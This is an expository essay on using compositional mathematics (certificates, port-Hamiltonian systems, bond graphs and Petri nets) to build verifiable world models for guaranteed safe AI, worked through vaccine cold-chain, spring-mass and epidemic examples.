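# Compositional open-systems mathematics as a basis for verifiable AI world models

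## What is a verifiable world model, and why build it from connected parts?

In work on proving AI systems safe, a world model is an explicit mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world responds to actions. It is verifiable if people or programs can prove claims about the model's behavior, for example that a modelled reservoir will not overflow under a given control policy. Engineers have long written such models for single machines and structures. The newer idea is to let an AI act only when a proof shows that its actions keep the modelled world within agreed limits. That would require models of systems much larger than a reservoir, with more kinds of parts. Some mathematicians think the way to build these models is to describe small systems along with their connections to the outside, then join the systems through those connections.

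Much of the mathematics for this already exists in separate pieces. Port-Hamiltonian systems and bond graphs describe how energy flows between physical components. Petri nets track discrete things such as trucks and orders. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine and translate into one another, can be used to connect models written in different styles.

### Model, specification, verifier

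Proposals to use proofs in this way have been called guaranteed safe AI since 2024, and they share three components. The world model describes how the AI affects the outside world. The specification states precisely which behaviours of the modelled system are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, a checkable object (such as a proof) that shows the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

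Suppose a health ministry lets an AI decide when each consignment of vaccines leaves, on which truck and by which route. Vaccines travel through a "cold chain" of refrigerated storage and transport. According to *BlockColdChain* (2021), national stores use cold rooms, freezers and sometimes refrigerated trucks, while a health centre usually has only a refrigerator, cold boxes and vaccine carriers. The AI must always keep the vaccines between 2 and 8°C in storage and in transit, the range that *An Iterative Cyclic Algorithm for Designing Vaccine Distribution Networks* (2019) gives. Ammann, in the second version of *Safeguarded AI* from May 2026, lists vaccine and drug supply chains among the systems that researchers should learn to model formally.

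The AI's output is a list of dispatch orders, and a list of orders has no temperature. To state the rule at all, someone has to write down how orders lead to journeys and how journeys lead to warm or cold vaccines. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, makes the point in general form. A specification that mentions only an AI's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, such as robustness to small malicious changes in the input, but it cannot express any physical kind of safety. (Both versions of *Safeguarded AI* set out the thesis of a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has changed its plans in between.)

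A toy version of the vaccine model shows what a certificate can look like. Let *T* be the temperature inside a cold box and *E* the temperature outside it. Leaving out the ice packs, the box warms according to Newton's law of cooling:

d*T*/d*t* = *k*(*E* − *T*)

Here *k* measures how poorly the box insulates. Suppose *k* is 0.01 per hour, the box leaves the store at 4°C, and the outside temperature varies between 10 and 40°C. The specification requires *T* to stay between 2 and 8°C throughout the journey. The outside air is always at least 10°C, so the box never cools below 4°C. It therefore warms by at most 0.01 × (40 − 4) = 0.36°C per hour, reaching at most 7.6°C after ten hours. So any dispatcher whose journeys all last ten hours or less meets the specification, however it works internally.

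That short argument covers all of the infinitely many possible weather patterns within the range, which tests cannot do. AI models are usually checked with fixed sets of test questions and attempts by skilled users to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple objects that these checks can prove a model has a problem, but when they find no fault, they give very little confidence that it has none.

Once the model includes some chance that a truck breaks down for a day, the absolute claim is false, and the best anyone can prove is a bound on the probability that it holds. Most of the certificates Dalrymple has in mind take this form: if condition A holds at the start, then the probability that B holds at some later time lies within a stated range. The claim changes from "never" to "with probability below one in a million", or whatever number the ministry will accept. The specification may also compare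 the AI with doing nothing, so that a refrigerator that would have failed anyway does not count against the dispatcher.

The scheme depends on certificates being easy to check, even though finding them can be very hard. A powerful AI that nobody fully trusts can search for a certificate, because a small program, simple enough for people to verify by hand, checks the result. Ammann notes that trust is then concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. A proof holds only within its model. If the real boxes leak heat twice as fast as the model assumes, the certificate remains formally correct, but a ten-hour trip at 40°C spoils the vaccines.

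### The other kind of world model

Machine learning researchers use the same phrase for something different. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned representation of an environment's dynamics that supports prediction, simulation and decision-making. Formally, it is a trained system that takes the current state and an action, and returns probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward. The idea goes back to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module trained to predict its future inputs, and a 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber made it popular. The term has since come to be used so loosely that Zidan and colleagues ask what counts as a world model. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a current example, a Google DeepMind system that generates worlds, with sound, which users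 can explore in real time.

These systems can predict impressively well and still lack the explicit variables that a proof needs. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, compared 200 works on learned world models with what a traditional simulator can do. They concluded that the models sample from visual patterns in their training data and do not solve physical laws. Objects appear or vanish without cause, and the same action has different consequences at different times. Of the 163 papers that built a system, only 6 offered a way to query the state of objects or the physical parameters while the model ran. (The count leaves out industrial systems described only in blog posts or technical reports, so it represents the research literature better than it represents products.) We cannot even state the vaccine rule for a convincing video of a truck on a hot road,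 because the video contains no variable *T*.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes prediction from safety assurance by purpose. Prediction estimates what is likely to happen. Safety assurance also has to cover what could happen when a sensor degrades or an assumption fails, and learned models usually leave such assumptions and limits outside the model. Zou still expects learned prediction to be part of the foundation for safer systems.

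Whether a model is explicit does not depend on whether a person or a machine made it. A neural network is a mathematical function, so an explicit model can include one, and must do so if the dispatcher is a neural network and the proof is about the dispatcher. Hand-written code can be just as opaque as a neural network. In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, davidad (the pen name of David Dalrymple) and Lynch (2023) complain that the best models in many fields exist only as custom programs, and that it is hard to have confidence in 100,000 lines of "mathematically ill-specified Python code". They want a model to have a meaning separate from any program that runs it, so that one can at least ask how closely the program approximates the model.

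### Open systems and how they join

One equation was enough to model the cold box. A usable model of a national cold chain would also have to include refrigerators, power cuts, roads, drivers, stock levels and demand, and nobody will write all of that as one block.

The box equation includes the outside temperature *E* but does not determine it. This makes the box an open system, which is a system described together with the points where it exchanges matter, energy, signals or information with its surroundings. Its interface is the declared set of variables or ports used for that exchange. For the box, *E* is the input and *T* is the output.

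Composition means building a larger system by connecting the interfaces of smaller ones. When the box is in a refrigerated truck, the truck's cargo temperature replaces *E*, and when the box is in a clinic, the room temperature does. The box and truck together are also an open system, since the weather and the road affect the truck, so a modeller can keep connecting systems until the model covers a country.

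The hope is that proofs can be combined too. Suppose one engineer proves that the truck's cargo space stays between 10 and 40°C, and another proves the ten-hour result for any box kept in that range. Together, the results show that the box in the truck is safe for ten hours, and neither engineer has to read the other's model. This is a compositional guarantee, a property of the whole that follows from the properties of the parts and how they are connected.

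### The case for building from parts

davidad and Lynch made their case in June 2023, on the website of the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory. It starts from what models of complex systems have to contain. Problems cross disciplines, and one field's working assumptions may be illegible to another. Systems are open. Time and space are continuous. Some behaviour is random, and some is worse than random because nobody knows the probabilities; the authors' example is the opponent in a game of chess. Processes can fail to finish or reject their inputs. And continuous and discrete parts affect each other.

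The vaccine chain has nearly all of this. Heat seeps into a box continuously, a truck departs at a definite moment, an engine fails at random, and a district officer may override the schedule for reasons no one can assign a probability to. The knowledge needed comes from refrigeration engineers, transport planners, electricity companies and epidemiologists, who do not share a modelling language.

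davidad and Lynch are quite modest about what a common framework would buy. They accept that models with all these features are in general too large to solve, exactly or numerically, and they do not promise new theorems about particular systems. A full model would still be useful as a reference, against which people could compare cheaper approximations and from which they could extract guarantees. Nor do they want one definition of "system" for everything. They would keep several classes, each with its own theorems, and translate formally between them, so that a smooth physical model keeps its special properties until someone connects it to a random one.

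The post closes with a much bolder claim, that category theory is the only conceptual tool mature and broad enough for the job, but it doesn't compare category theory to any rival. Its central technical proposals are also conjectures, and the programme it describes could take decades.

ARIA's documents add a more practical argument about who writes models and how they change. The *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) envisages a shared workbench for stakeholders, domain experts and AI assistants. It judges existing languages for digital twins (software replicas of physical equipment), such as Modelica, inadequate for expressing probabilistic models or tracking their versions, let alone for proofs about neural controllers. Dalrymple wants models from different fields to affect each other, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model changes demand in a power-grid model. Dalrymple also wants updates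 to arrive as small patches, much as programmers revise software. Two years later, Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users, with many working on separate copies. When two edits conflict, the system would identify the constraint they violate, and adding a fact should not require checking everything again.

When a clinic in the vaccine chain buys a new refrigerator, the modeler would replace one part of the model. If the new part has the same interface and meets the same guarantee, every proof that relied on the old part still holds. If the model were written as a single block, the modeler would have to redo the proofs to be sure they still held.

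This is an advantage only if guarantees about the parts still hold once the parts are connected, and often they don't. In September 2026 the research lab Ink & Switch published a model for ARIA's programme in which road tankers deliver liquid gas to customers. One customer's tank triggers an order at 16 units and loses about 0.96 units an hour, so it has roughly 17 hours left. A tanker takes about six hours to arrive, which leaves plenty of time. But if a second customer shares the tanker, it may be up to nine hours from finishing that customer's delivery when the first customer's order comes in. It then needs about four hours to get home and another six to reach the first customer. That can take 19 hours in all, so the tank can run dry even though nothing about the first customer's site has changed. One of the questions Dalrymple listed for the programme's mathematicians was whether safety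 proofs for components could yield a safety proof for the whole.

### Five tests for a formalism

Whether any of these formalisms can support a verifiable world model comes down to five questions.

1. What can it express? The vaccine chain needs heat flow, discrete dispatch decisions, random breakdowns and human choices with no known probability, either in one formalism or in several that connect.
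2. Do models compose? Joining two models should produce another model with a definite meaning, and the order in which people join the parts should not affect the result.
3. Do guarantees compose? The shared tanker is the kind of case a method has to catch: each customer is fine alone, and the pair is not.
4. Does checking stay affordable? A method that handles one clinic in a second, but doubles its running time with every clinic added, will never reach a country.
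5. Can people audit the model and compare it with reality? Dalrymple requires teams of humans to audit the models, because every certificate rests on them. A refrigeration engineer should be able to find the value of *k* and object that it belongs to a new box and not to one with a cracked lid, and a temperature logger inside the box should be able to settle the matter.

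## What do port-Hamiltonian systems and bond graphs guarantee about physical systems?

The best-developed way to model physical equipment as connected parts is to track energy. Motors, springs, pumps and circuits all store energy, lose some of it as heat and pass the rest to each other. Bond graphs are diagrams of these exchanges. Port-Hamiltonian systems are a standard way to write the equations, and a theorem describes what happens when two of these systems are connected.

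### Diagrams of power

Henry Paynter, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invented bond graphs. Owen Lynch's thesis, *Relational Composition of Physical Systems* (2023), traces their history back to 1959. Each line in a bond graph, called a bond, carries two variables, effort and flow, whose product is the power passing along the bond. In a wire, the effort is voltage and the flow is current, and volts times amperes gives watts. For a moving part, force times velocity also gives watts.

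| Domain | Effort | Flow | Parts that store energy | Parts that lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | voltage | current | capacitor, coil | resistor |
| Mechanical | force | velocity | spring, moving mass | damper |
| Hydraulic | pressure | volume per second | raised tank, fluid moving in a long pipe | narrow valve |

Junctions connect bonds. At a 1-junction, all the bonds have the same flow and their efforts add up to zero. At a 0-junction, they have the same effort and their flows add up to zero. Either way, the powers add up to zero, so a junction neither stores nor loses energy.

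When a spring and a damper (such as a shock absorber) connect a mass sliding on a rail to a wall, all three parts share the mass's velocity, so they meet at a 1-junction. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a single loop share one current, so they have the same bond graph. A 1 kg mass with a 4 N/m spring and a 0.5 N·s/m damper obeys the same equations as a 1 henry coil with a 0.25 farad capacitor and a 0.5 ohm resistor, so anything proved about the energy of one system also holds for the other.

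Other elements convert power between domains. In an ideal electric motor, torque is proportional to current and voltage is proportional to speed, with the same constant, so the mechanical power out equals the electrical power in. A modeller could trace power this way from a refrigerated truck's battery, through a motor, to the compressor.

### The energy inequality

In the 1990s the control theorists Bernhard Maschke and Arjan van der Schaft put this bookkeeping into a general set of equations:

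d*x*/d*t* = (*J* − *R*)∇*H* + *gu*

*y* = *g*ᵀ∇*H*

The vector *x* is the system's state. The Hamiltonian *H*(*x*) is the total stored energy, and ∇*H* lists how fast *H* changes with each entry of *x*. The port has input *u* and output *y*, and *y*ᵀ*u* is the power coming in. The matrix *J* describes how energy moves within the system, *R* describes the losses, and *g* describes where the port attaches. *J* must be antisymmetric (*J*ᵀ = −*J*), and *R* must be symmetric and positive semidefinite (*z*ᵀ*Rz* ≥ 0 for every vector *z*).

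For the sliding mass, the state consists of the displacement *q* and the momentum *p*. The stored energy is *H* = 2*q*² + *p*²/2, with the first term for the spring and the second for the motion. Writing *v* for the velocity, the general equations become

d*q*/d*t* = *v*

d*p*/d*t* = −4*q* − 0.5*v* + *u*

*y* = *v*

This is just Newton's second law with a spring force, a damping force and an outside push *u*.

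To find out how fast the stored energy changes in any such system, start from the chain rule, d*H*/d*t* = ∇*H*ᵀ(d*x*/d*t*), and put in the equation for d*x*/d*t*:

d*H*/d*t* = ∇*H*ᵀ*J*∇*H* − ∇*H*ᵀ*R*∇*H* + ∇*H*ᵀ*gu*

The term with *J* is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, ∇*H*ᵀ*J*ᵀ∇*H*. But *J*ᵀ = −*J*, so the number equals its own negative and has to be zero. The term with *R* only ever subtracts. The last term is *y*ᵀ*u*. That leaves

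d*H*/d*t* = *y*ᵀ*u* − ∇*H*ᵀ*R*∇*H* ≤ *y*ᵀ*u*

So the stored energy cannot grow faster than power comes in through the port. This makes the system passive, meaning it cannot give out more energy than it has stored and received. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems Beyond Joules* (Muñoz-Arias, 2026) adds the condition that *H* has a lower bound. Without this bound, a weight could fall forever and keep giving out energy while still fitting the equations.

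If we pull the mass 1 m from its resting position and let go, the spring initially holds ½ × 4 × 1² = 2 J. With no outside push, *H* can never exceed 2 J. Since 2*q*² is part of *H*, it can't exceed 2 J either, so the displacement never exceeds 1 m. By the same argument, the speed never exceeds 2 m/s.

This short proof is a certificate in the sense used for the vaccine box, and it doesn't require solving the equations. It doesn't use the damper's value either, so it still holds if the damper wears out. But the bound can be loose. Solving the equations shows that the mass gets only about 0.67 m past the resting position on the far side.

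### Connecting passive parts

Suppose someone attaches an unknown device to the mass. The device takes the mass's velocity as input and returns a force. We know only that it is passive and stores 1 J of energy when the mass is released.

Call the mass's input and output *u*₁ and *y*₁, and the device's *u*₂ and *y*₂. The connection sets *u*₂ = *y*₁ and *u*₁ = −*y*₂, with a minus sign because the device pushes back. Adding the two energy inequalities shows that the total energy grows no faster than

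*y*₁ᵀ*u*₁ + *y*₂ᵀ*u*₂ = −*y*₁ᵀ*y*₂ + *y*₂ᵀ*y*₁ = 0

The power that leaves one part enters the other, so the exchanged power cancels when we add the two parts' power balances. If there are also outside inputs, only the power they supply remains, so the combined system is also passive. Borja and Ortega (2026), in *Introduction to Passivity-based Control*, call this result, the passivity theorem, one of the most celebrated in passivity theory.

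The mass and the device start with a total of 3 J. The device cannot hold less than 0 J, so the mass and spring can never hold more than 3 J. This means 2*q*² ≤ 3, so the displacement never exceeds √1.5, or about 1.22 m. The bound is the same whether the device is a pendulum, a circuit with a motor or a tank of sloshing water.

This guarantee is truly compositional and easy to extend, since adding a part means adding one number. But it gets weaker as the system grows. With a hundred attached devices holding 1 J each, the bound is about 7.1 m, because it has to cover the case where all the energy ends up in one spring. The bound also depends on knowing the spring's stiffness. If the stiffness is really 3 N/m, the mass with one device attached could in principle reach 1.29 m.

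Borja and Ortega also describe a more general version, in which surplus dissipation in one part makes up for a shortage in another. For example, a device that pushes the mass in its direction of motion with 0.3 N for every metre per second is not passive. But the damper resists with 0.5 N for every metre per second, so the total energy still falls. If the device pushed with 0.6 N instead, the total energy would rise.

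Real systems often have many ports and more complicated connections than this. The general description of a connection is a Dirac structure, the set of all combinations of efforts and flows that the connection allows. Each combination must have zero total power, and the set must be as large as that rule permits. For an electrical circuit, *An Energy-based, always Index ≤1 and Structurally Amenable Electrical Circuit Model* (2021) identifies the Dirac structure with, essentially, Kirchhoff's laws: the currents at each node sum to zero, and so do the voltages around each loop. If the connections are constant, composing Dirac structures gives another Dirac structure, so joining port-Hamiltonian systems repeatedly still gives a port-Hamiltonian system.

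Kirchhoff (2026), in *Interconnection of port-Hamiltonian systems is not dynamical*, found an exception. When the connection changes with the state of the system, the merged model can have more solutions than the connected parts do. Merging removes the variables at the joined ports. In Kirchhoff's example, the merged equations allow a smooth motion during which one of the removed variables would have to become infinite.

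The standard equations above don't have this problem, and neither do systems with constant connections. Kirchhoff describes the example as obscure. The error also doesn't invalidate safety proofs, because the merged model still contains every motion of the connected parts, and anything proved about all the motions in the model is therefore true of those motions.

### Do the connections need solving?

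Joining ports can add algebraic constraints to a model's differential equations, which generally makes the model harder to simulate. For example, two masses bolted together must have the same velocity, so their momenta are no longer independent.

Category theorists have tried to define joining precisely. Brandon Coya's *A Compositional Framework for Bond Graphs* (2017) does this for bond graphs. According to Lynch's thesis, Coya specifies the diagrams by basic pieces and rules for when two diagrams are equal, and interprets each diagram as a "Lagrangian relation", which is a set of permitted values at the ports. Lynch notes that this doesn't cover port-Hamiltonian systems. Lynch's own formalism doesn't quite match how engineers use bond graphs, so the thesis introduces a new notation, "Dirac diagrams".

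Capucci, Lynch and Spivak (2024), in *Organizing Physics with Open Energy-Driven Systems*, avoid the constraints by giving each system a direction. Their open energy-driven system has a state, an energy function, an output, and a "reaction", a rule that turns slopes in the energy into motion. The reaction moves the state sideways across the slope in Hamiltonian mechanics, which keeps the energy constant, and straight down the slope in gradient descent.

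Their example is a pendulum whose input is the position and velocity of its pivot and whose output is the position and velocity of its bob. A double pendulum uses the first bob as the second pivot. The energies add, each pendulum keeps its own reaction, and forces pass back from the second pendulum to the first. The composition creates no new constraints. Capucci and colleagues prove that joining the systems and then translating them into differential equations gives the same result as translating each one first and then joining the equations.

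This is a clean result about meaning, but it doesn't include a bound like the 1.22 m above. The double pendulum example also gets the physics wrong. The paper defines the first pendulum's rotational velocity ω₁ as its angular momentum divided by its moment of inertia. But under Hamilton's equations with the summed energy, the first angle θ₁ changes at the rate 2ω₁ + ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂), which equals ω₁ only by coincidence. Hanging a second pendulum from the first changes the relation between momentum and velocity, and adding the energies doesn't account for that change. The joined model is well defined, but it isn't a model of a double pendulum. An engineer auditing a world model would need to catch this kind of mistake, because the category theory doesn't rule it out.

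### Passive does not mean safe

Passivity is useful to robot designers because they rarely have a model of everything a robot arm will touch. A table or a door cannot generate energy, so a passive arm stays stable in contact with it. *Converse passivity theorems* (2017) proves that, conversely, a system that is stable when connected to every passive system must itself be passive. For reasons like these, researchers often consider passivity necessary for safety, as *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) reports.

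Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) call this view naive in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*. What counts as safe depends on the task and the hazard, and some tasks, such as walking, need a continuous supply of energy that a purely passive design cannot provide. Passivity is also not sufficient for safety, because a system with a large but finite store of energy can release it dangerously fast, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Both papers come mainly from the University of Twente, where researchers have worked on energy-based robot control for years, so the criticism comes from people who favor the method.

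Even a limit on a robot's energy does not determine how much a collision will hurt someone. Zanella and colleagues examine the collision model behind ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work next to people. The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them that represents the tissue. A robot with an effective mass of 3 kg moving at 1 m/s carries 1.5 J. If it hits a 1 kg body part that can recoil, their formula gives only 0.375 J for compressing the tissue. If the body part is stuck against a table, all 1.5 J can go into compressing it. The robot's shape also matters, since a needle causes sharp pain at an energy that is harmless when delivered by a foam ball.

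The energy bound may also limit the wrong quantity. For example, a fragile object might sit 0.9 m from the sliding mass's resting position, on the far side from the release. The mass stops at 0.67 m and never touches the object, but the energy argument only shows that the mass stays within 1 m, so it can't rule out a collision. One could use a more precise argument or add a controller that enforces the position limit directly.

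Control barrier functions are a common tool for the second option. *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers* (2024) applies them to port-Hamiltonian systems. The designer chooses a safe set of states, and a filter changes each command only as much as needed to keep the state inside that set. Keeping the state there can conflict with passivity. *Constrained Passive Interaction Control* (2024) keeps the robot passive only when that is feasible and breaks none of the constraints.

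### Controllers with a power supply

An AI usually controls machinery through motors and pumps that draw power from an outside supply. The passivity theorem applies only if the controller is also passive at its port, and ordinary control software often isn't. For example, when something blocks a robot arm that is following a planned path, the controller pushes harder to reduce the error. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) warns that the energy this generates inside the system can grow without limit.

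Changing the stiffness of a controlled joint can also inject energy, even if the joint is passive at each fixed stiffness. Suppose a controller can switch the sliding mass's spring between 4 and 9 N/m. It stiffens the spring whenever the mass is furthest from the middle and relaxes it whenever the mass passes the middle. Stiffening the spring when the mass is 1 m from the middle adds 2.5 J, and relaxing it removes none because the spring is then unstretched. Even with the damper working, each swing goes about 9% further than the last.

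Engineers can limit the energy a controller puts into a machine by using an energy tank, a virtual store of energy tracked in software. The software subtracts whatever energy the controller supplies and cuts the controller off when the tank is nearly empty. Until then, the tank places no restriction on what the controller does. Califano and colleagues give the example of a constant force on a mass. With a 1 kg mass, a force of 1 N and a tank of 1 J, the tank runs out after about 1.4 seconds.

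The tank restores passivity for any controller, even one that nobody understands, which is attractive if the controller is an AI. But someone has to choose how much energy the tank starts with. If it starts with too little, the robot stops partway through its task. With 1,000 J in the tank, the sliding mass is still formally passive, but the guaranteed limit on its displacement is over 22 m. Zanella and colleagues say the tank then becomes just a trick for proving passivity. Later designs add "valves" that limit power as well as total energy.

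Some equipment needs power just to stay in a steady state. A capacitor with a resistor across it leaks charge, so holding its voltage steady takes a constant supply of energy, which a controller with a finite store of energy can't provide forever. Borja and Ortega call this problem the dissipation obstacle. A vaccine refrigerator in a warm room also needs continuing power because heat keeps leaking in. Friction in a robot arm is easier to deal with because it disappears when the arm stops.

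### From equations to computer steps

The inequality holds for continuous time, but computers simulate the system in steps. The simplest method calculates the current rates of change and assumes they stay the same until the next step. For the sliding mass, this makes the simulated swing grow if the steps are longer than 0.125 seconds. With steps of 0.2 seconds, it grows by about 3% per step, even though the equations guarantee that the swing never exceeds 1 m.

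Shorter steps help, but a discrete gradient is a neater solution. It replaces ∇*H* with an average slope, chosen so that multiplying it by the change in *x* gives the exact change in *H*. The derivation of the energy inequality then works for each step as it did for continuous time. Muñoz-Arias describes how Falaize and Hélie used this method to simulate analog audio circuits, where it keeps the power balance exact and the simulation stable.

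That fixes the simulation, but not necessarily the machine. A digital controller that imitates a spring measures the position, then holds its force constant until the next measurement. The force therefore lags, so it is too weak while the "spring" is being squeezed and too strong while it expands. The proof has to include this delay because it makes the "spring" give back slightly more energy than it took in.

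### Chance and heat

Random forces remove the hard limit. *Stochastic port-Hamiltonian systems* (2019) extends the framework to systems with noise. If the sliding mass receives random pushes, modelled as white noise of unit strength, they add half a joule per second on average, and the system's average energy rises until the damper removes energy at the same rate. The mass then jitters forever and, in the long run, spends about 5% of its time more than 1 m from the middle. It will eventually exceed any given distance, so, as with the truck breakdowns in the vaccine model, one can prove only a bound on the probability of exceeding it.

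Heat requires a bigger change. In the standard equations, *R* removes energy without tracking where it goes, but a model of a vaccine box has to track heat. Muñoz-Arias explains the difficulty with two bodies at different temperatures. Heat passing between them increases their total entropy but leaves their total energy unchanged, so a term that subtracts energy can't describe it.

Ramirez, Maschke and Sbarbaro introduced irreversible port-Hamiltonian systems in 2013 to handle this. Their form builds both energy conservation and non-negative entropy production into the equations. Let the bodies have absolute temperatures *T*₁ and *T*₂, and let heat flow from the first to the second at the rate κ(*T*₁ − *T*₂). The first body's entropy changes at the rate −κ(*T*₁ − *T*₂)/*T*₁, and the second's at κ(*T*₁ − *T*₂)/*T*₂. Multiplying each rate by that body's temperature and adding the results gives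 zero, so energy is conserved. Adding the rates directly gives κ(*T*₁ − *T*₂)²/(*T*₁*T*₂), which is never negative, so total entropy never decreases.

Because the total energy stays constant, it can't show that a system is settling down. Researchers use other quantities for that, such as exergy, the useful work one could extract given the temperature of the surroundings. A vaccine box at 4°C in air at 40°C has some exergy, because one could run a small engine on the temperature difference. Without power, its exergy can only fall, but this only proves that the box drifts towards 40°C, which is what the health ministry is worried about. It barely limits the temperature, since a box at about 79°C would have the same exergy as one at 4°C. The ten-hour proof for the cold box worked because it used the speed of the heat flow, which passivity alone does not limit.

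### When *H* is not energy

The derivation of the inequality doesn't require *H* to be energy. Muñoz-Arias reviews systems in which it isn't, including traffic, predators and prey, and the training of neural networks. In the classic predator–prey equations, *H* is a combination of the two population sizes that stays constant over time, and researchers have used it to design harvesting rules that keep both species alive. Others have connected a pricing algorithm, whose *H* is an abstract function, to a model of a power grid, whose *H* is real energy, and proved that the combined system is stable.

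So the approach could in principle extend to the parts of a vaccine chain that don't involve physical energy. Muñoz-Arias suggests treating stocks as the stored quantity, shipments as flows and prices as efforts, but found no peer-reviewed port-Hamiltonian model of a supply chain. Work on epidemics was limited to preprints that did not include ports or control. Muñoz-Arias's sensible test for such models is whether the port-Hamiltonian form reveals a conservation law or a way to control the system that was not already obvious.

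Individual decisions are harder to model this way, because the equations describe smooth change and a dispatcher either sends a truck or doesn't. Some bond graphs have junctions that switch on and off, but an instant switch can break the continuity of power that the method relies on. And a box of vaccines in a store has no energy that determines which clinic it goes to next.

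## What can be proved with ordinary Petri nets, and what happens when they are joined?

A Petri net is a diagram for things that come in whole numbers, such as trucks, orders and patients. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens out of some places and put them into others. In a net of the vaccine chain, each token in one place could stand for a free truck, and each token in another for a box waiting in the store. When a "dispatch" transition fires, it would take one token from each of these places and put one in a third, for loaded trucks on the road. A transition either fires or doesn't, so a Petri net can directly describe the dispatcher's decisions, which smooth equations handle badly.

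A marking lists how many tokens each place holds, and it is the entire state of the net. For a transition τ, let *s*(τ) list the tokens it takes from each place and *t*(τ) the tokens it puts there. The rule for firing, as Master and Moeller (2025) give it in *Colored Petri Nets are Monoidal Double Functors*, is that τ can fire from a marking *m* if *m* ≥ *s*(τ) in every place. The new marking is then

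*m*′ = *m* − *s*(τ) + *t*(τ)

If several transitions can fire, the net doesn't determine which goes first or how long anything takes. A proof about the net therefore has to cover every possible order of events.

### An epidemic in a matrix

In a standard epidemic model, for example, each token is a person, and the places are *S* (susceptible), *I* (infected) and *R* (recovered). Infection takes one token from *S* and one from *I*, and puts two in *I*. Recovery takes one token from *I* and puts one in *R*.

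The incidence matrix *C* has a row for each place and a column for each transition. Each entry is the number of tokens the transition adds to the place, minus the number it removes.

| | Infection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | −1 | 0 |
| *I* | +1 | −1 |
| *R* | 0 | +1 |

If the vector *x* counts how often each transition fires, the marking afterwards is *m*′ = *m* + *Cx*. For example, if 97 people are susceptible and 3 are infected at the start, 10 infections and 4 recoveries leave 87 susceptible, 9 infected and 4 recovered.

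The total is still 100, which follows from the matrix. A row vector *w* that assigns a weight to each place is called a place invariant if *wC* = 0. The weighted total then never changes, because *wm*′ = *wm* + *wCx* = *wm*. With weights (1, 1, 1), the infection column gives −1 + 1 + 0 = 0 and the recovery column gives 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, so *S* + *I* + *R* is constant. These weights are a certificate that anyone can check by adding up two columns, and it works for a population of any size.

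The matrix loses some information. Infection needs an infected person to be present, but that person is still infected afterwards, so the column for infection would look the same if people became infected by themselves. With 100 susceptible people and nobody infected, the equation *m*′ = *m* + *Cx* allows one person to fall ill, although the net doesn't. The equation is an over-approximation. It includes every marking the net can reach and may include some it can't, so any marking it rules out is impossible in the net.

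### Questions about what can happen

Invariants are one way of answering questions about which markings a net can reach. Five properties cover most of these questions.

| Property | Meaning | A safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Some sequence of firings leads from the starting marking to exactly the given one | Can all 500 boxes end up at one clinic? |
| Coverability | Some sequence leads to at least the given number of tokens in each place | Can two trucks ever be in the same loading bay? |
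| Boundedness | There is a fixed limit that no place ever exceeds | Can unfilled orders pile up forever? |
| Liveness | Whatever has happened so far, every transition can still fire at some later point | Will it always remain possible to recall a batch? |
| Deadlock | The net reaches a marking from which no transition can fire | Can the whole chain get stuck? |

Many rules about what must never happen are coverability questions. For example, a rule that only one truck may be in the loading bay is broken whenever two or more are there, wherever the other trucks are.

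A deadlock isn't always bad. The epidemic net always ends in one because it allows at most 97 infections and 100 recoveries. It stops when nobody is infected.

The gas delivery model from Ink & Switch started as a plain Petri net with one customer, whose tank holds 54 units. Liquid plus empty space always equals 54, which is a place invariant. The tank starts with 42 units, the supplier orders a load of 12 when the level is down to 15, and at most two loads can be on order at once. After an order, the level can therefore rise to at most 15 + 24 = 39. The tank never fills up, so the relief valve for a full tank never opens.

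Ink & Switch also tried a different policy, in which the supplier ignores evaporation and orders after the customer has used 8 units. If the customer uses 5 units and the rest evaporates, the tank is empty, the count of used units is stuck at 5, and no transition can fire. In a later timed version of the model, the customer uses gas five times as fast as it evaporates, so a few simulated runs could easily miss this deadlock.

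But the plain net also raises false alarms. It has no clock, so it allows the customer to use up the whole tank before the tanker leaves the depot. Adding times to the transitions rules out some orders of events. As long as it doesn't allow any new ones, a proof that something never happens still holds in the timed net, but a warning that something can happen may not.

### Joining nets at a shared place

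To add vaccination to the epidemic, we use a new net with places *S* and *V* and one transition, which moves a token from *S* to *V*. On its own, this net keeps *S* + *V* constant. Joining the nets at *S* merges their *S* places into one, so that infection and vaccination draw on the same people.

| | Infection | Recovery | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| *I* | +1 | −1 | 0 |
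| *R* | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| *V* | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The old invariant, *S* + *I* + *R*, is no longer constant, because weights (1, 1, 1, 0) give −1 in the vaccination column and each vaccination therefore lowers the sum by one. Weights (1, 1, 1, 1) give zero in every column, so *S* + *I* + *R* + *V* is constant.

When nets are joined at places, a weighting is an invariant of the whole net exactly when its restriction to each part is an invariant of that part. We can therefore find the invariants of the joined net without building its incidence matrix.

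To prove this, let *P* and *Q* be the parts. Joining them merges places but not transitions, so each transition of the whole comes from exactly one part. A transition from *P* changes only places in *P*, so the weighted change it causes is the same in the whole as in *P* alone. Let *w*ₚ and *w*_q be the weights restricted to the two parts, and *C*ₚ and *C*_q their incidence matrices. The columns of *wC* are the columns of *w*ₚ*C*ₚ followed by those of *w*_q*C*_q, so *wC* is zero exactly when *w*ₚ*C*ₚ and *w*_q*C*_q are both zero.

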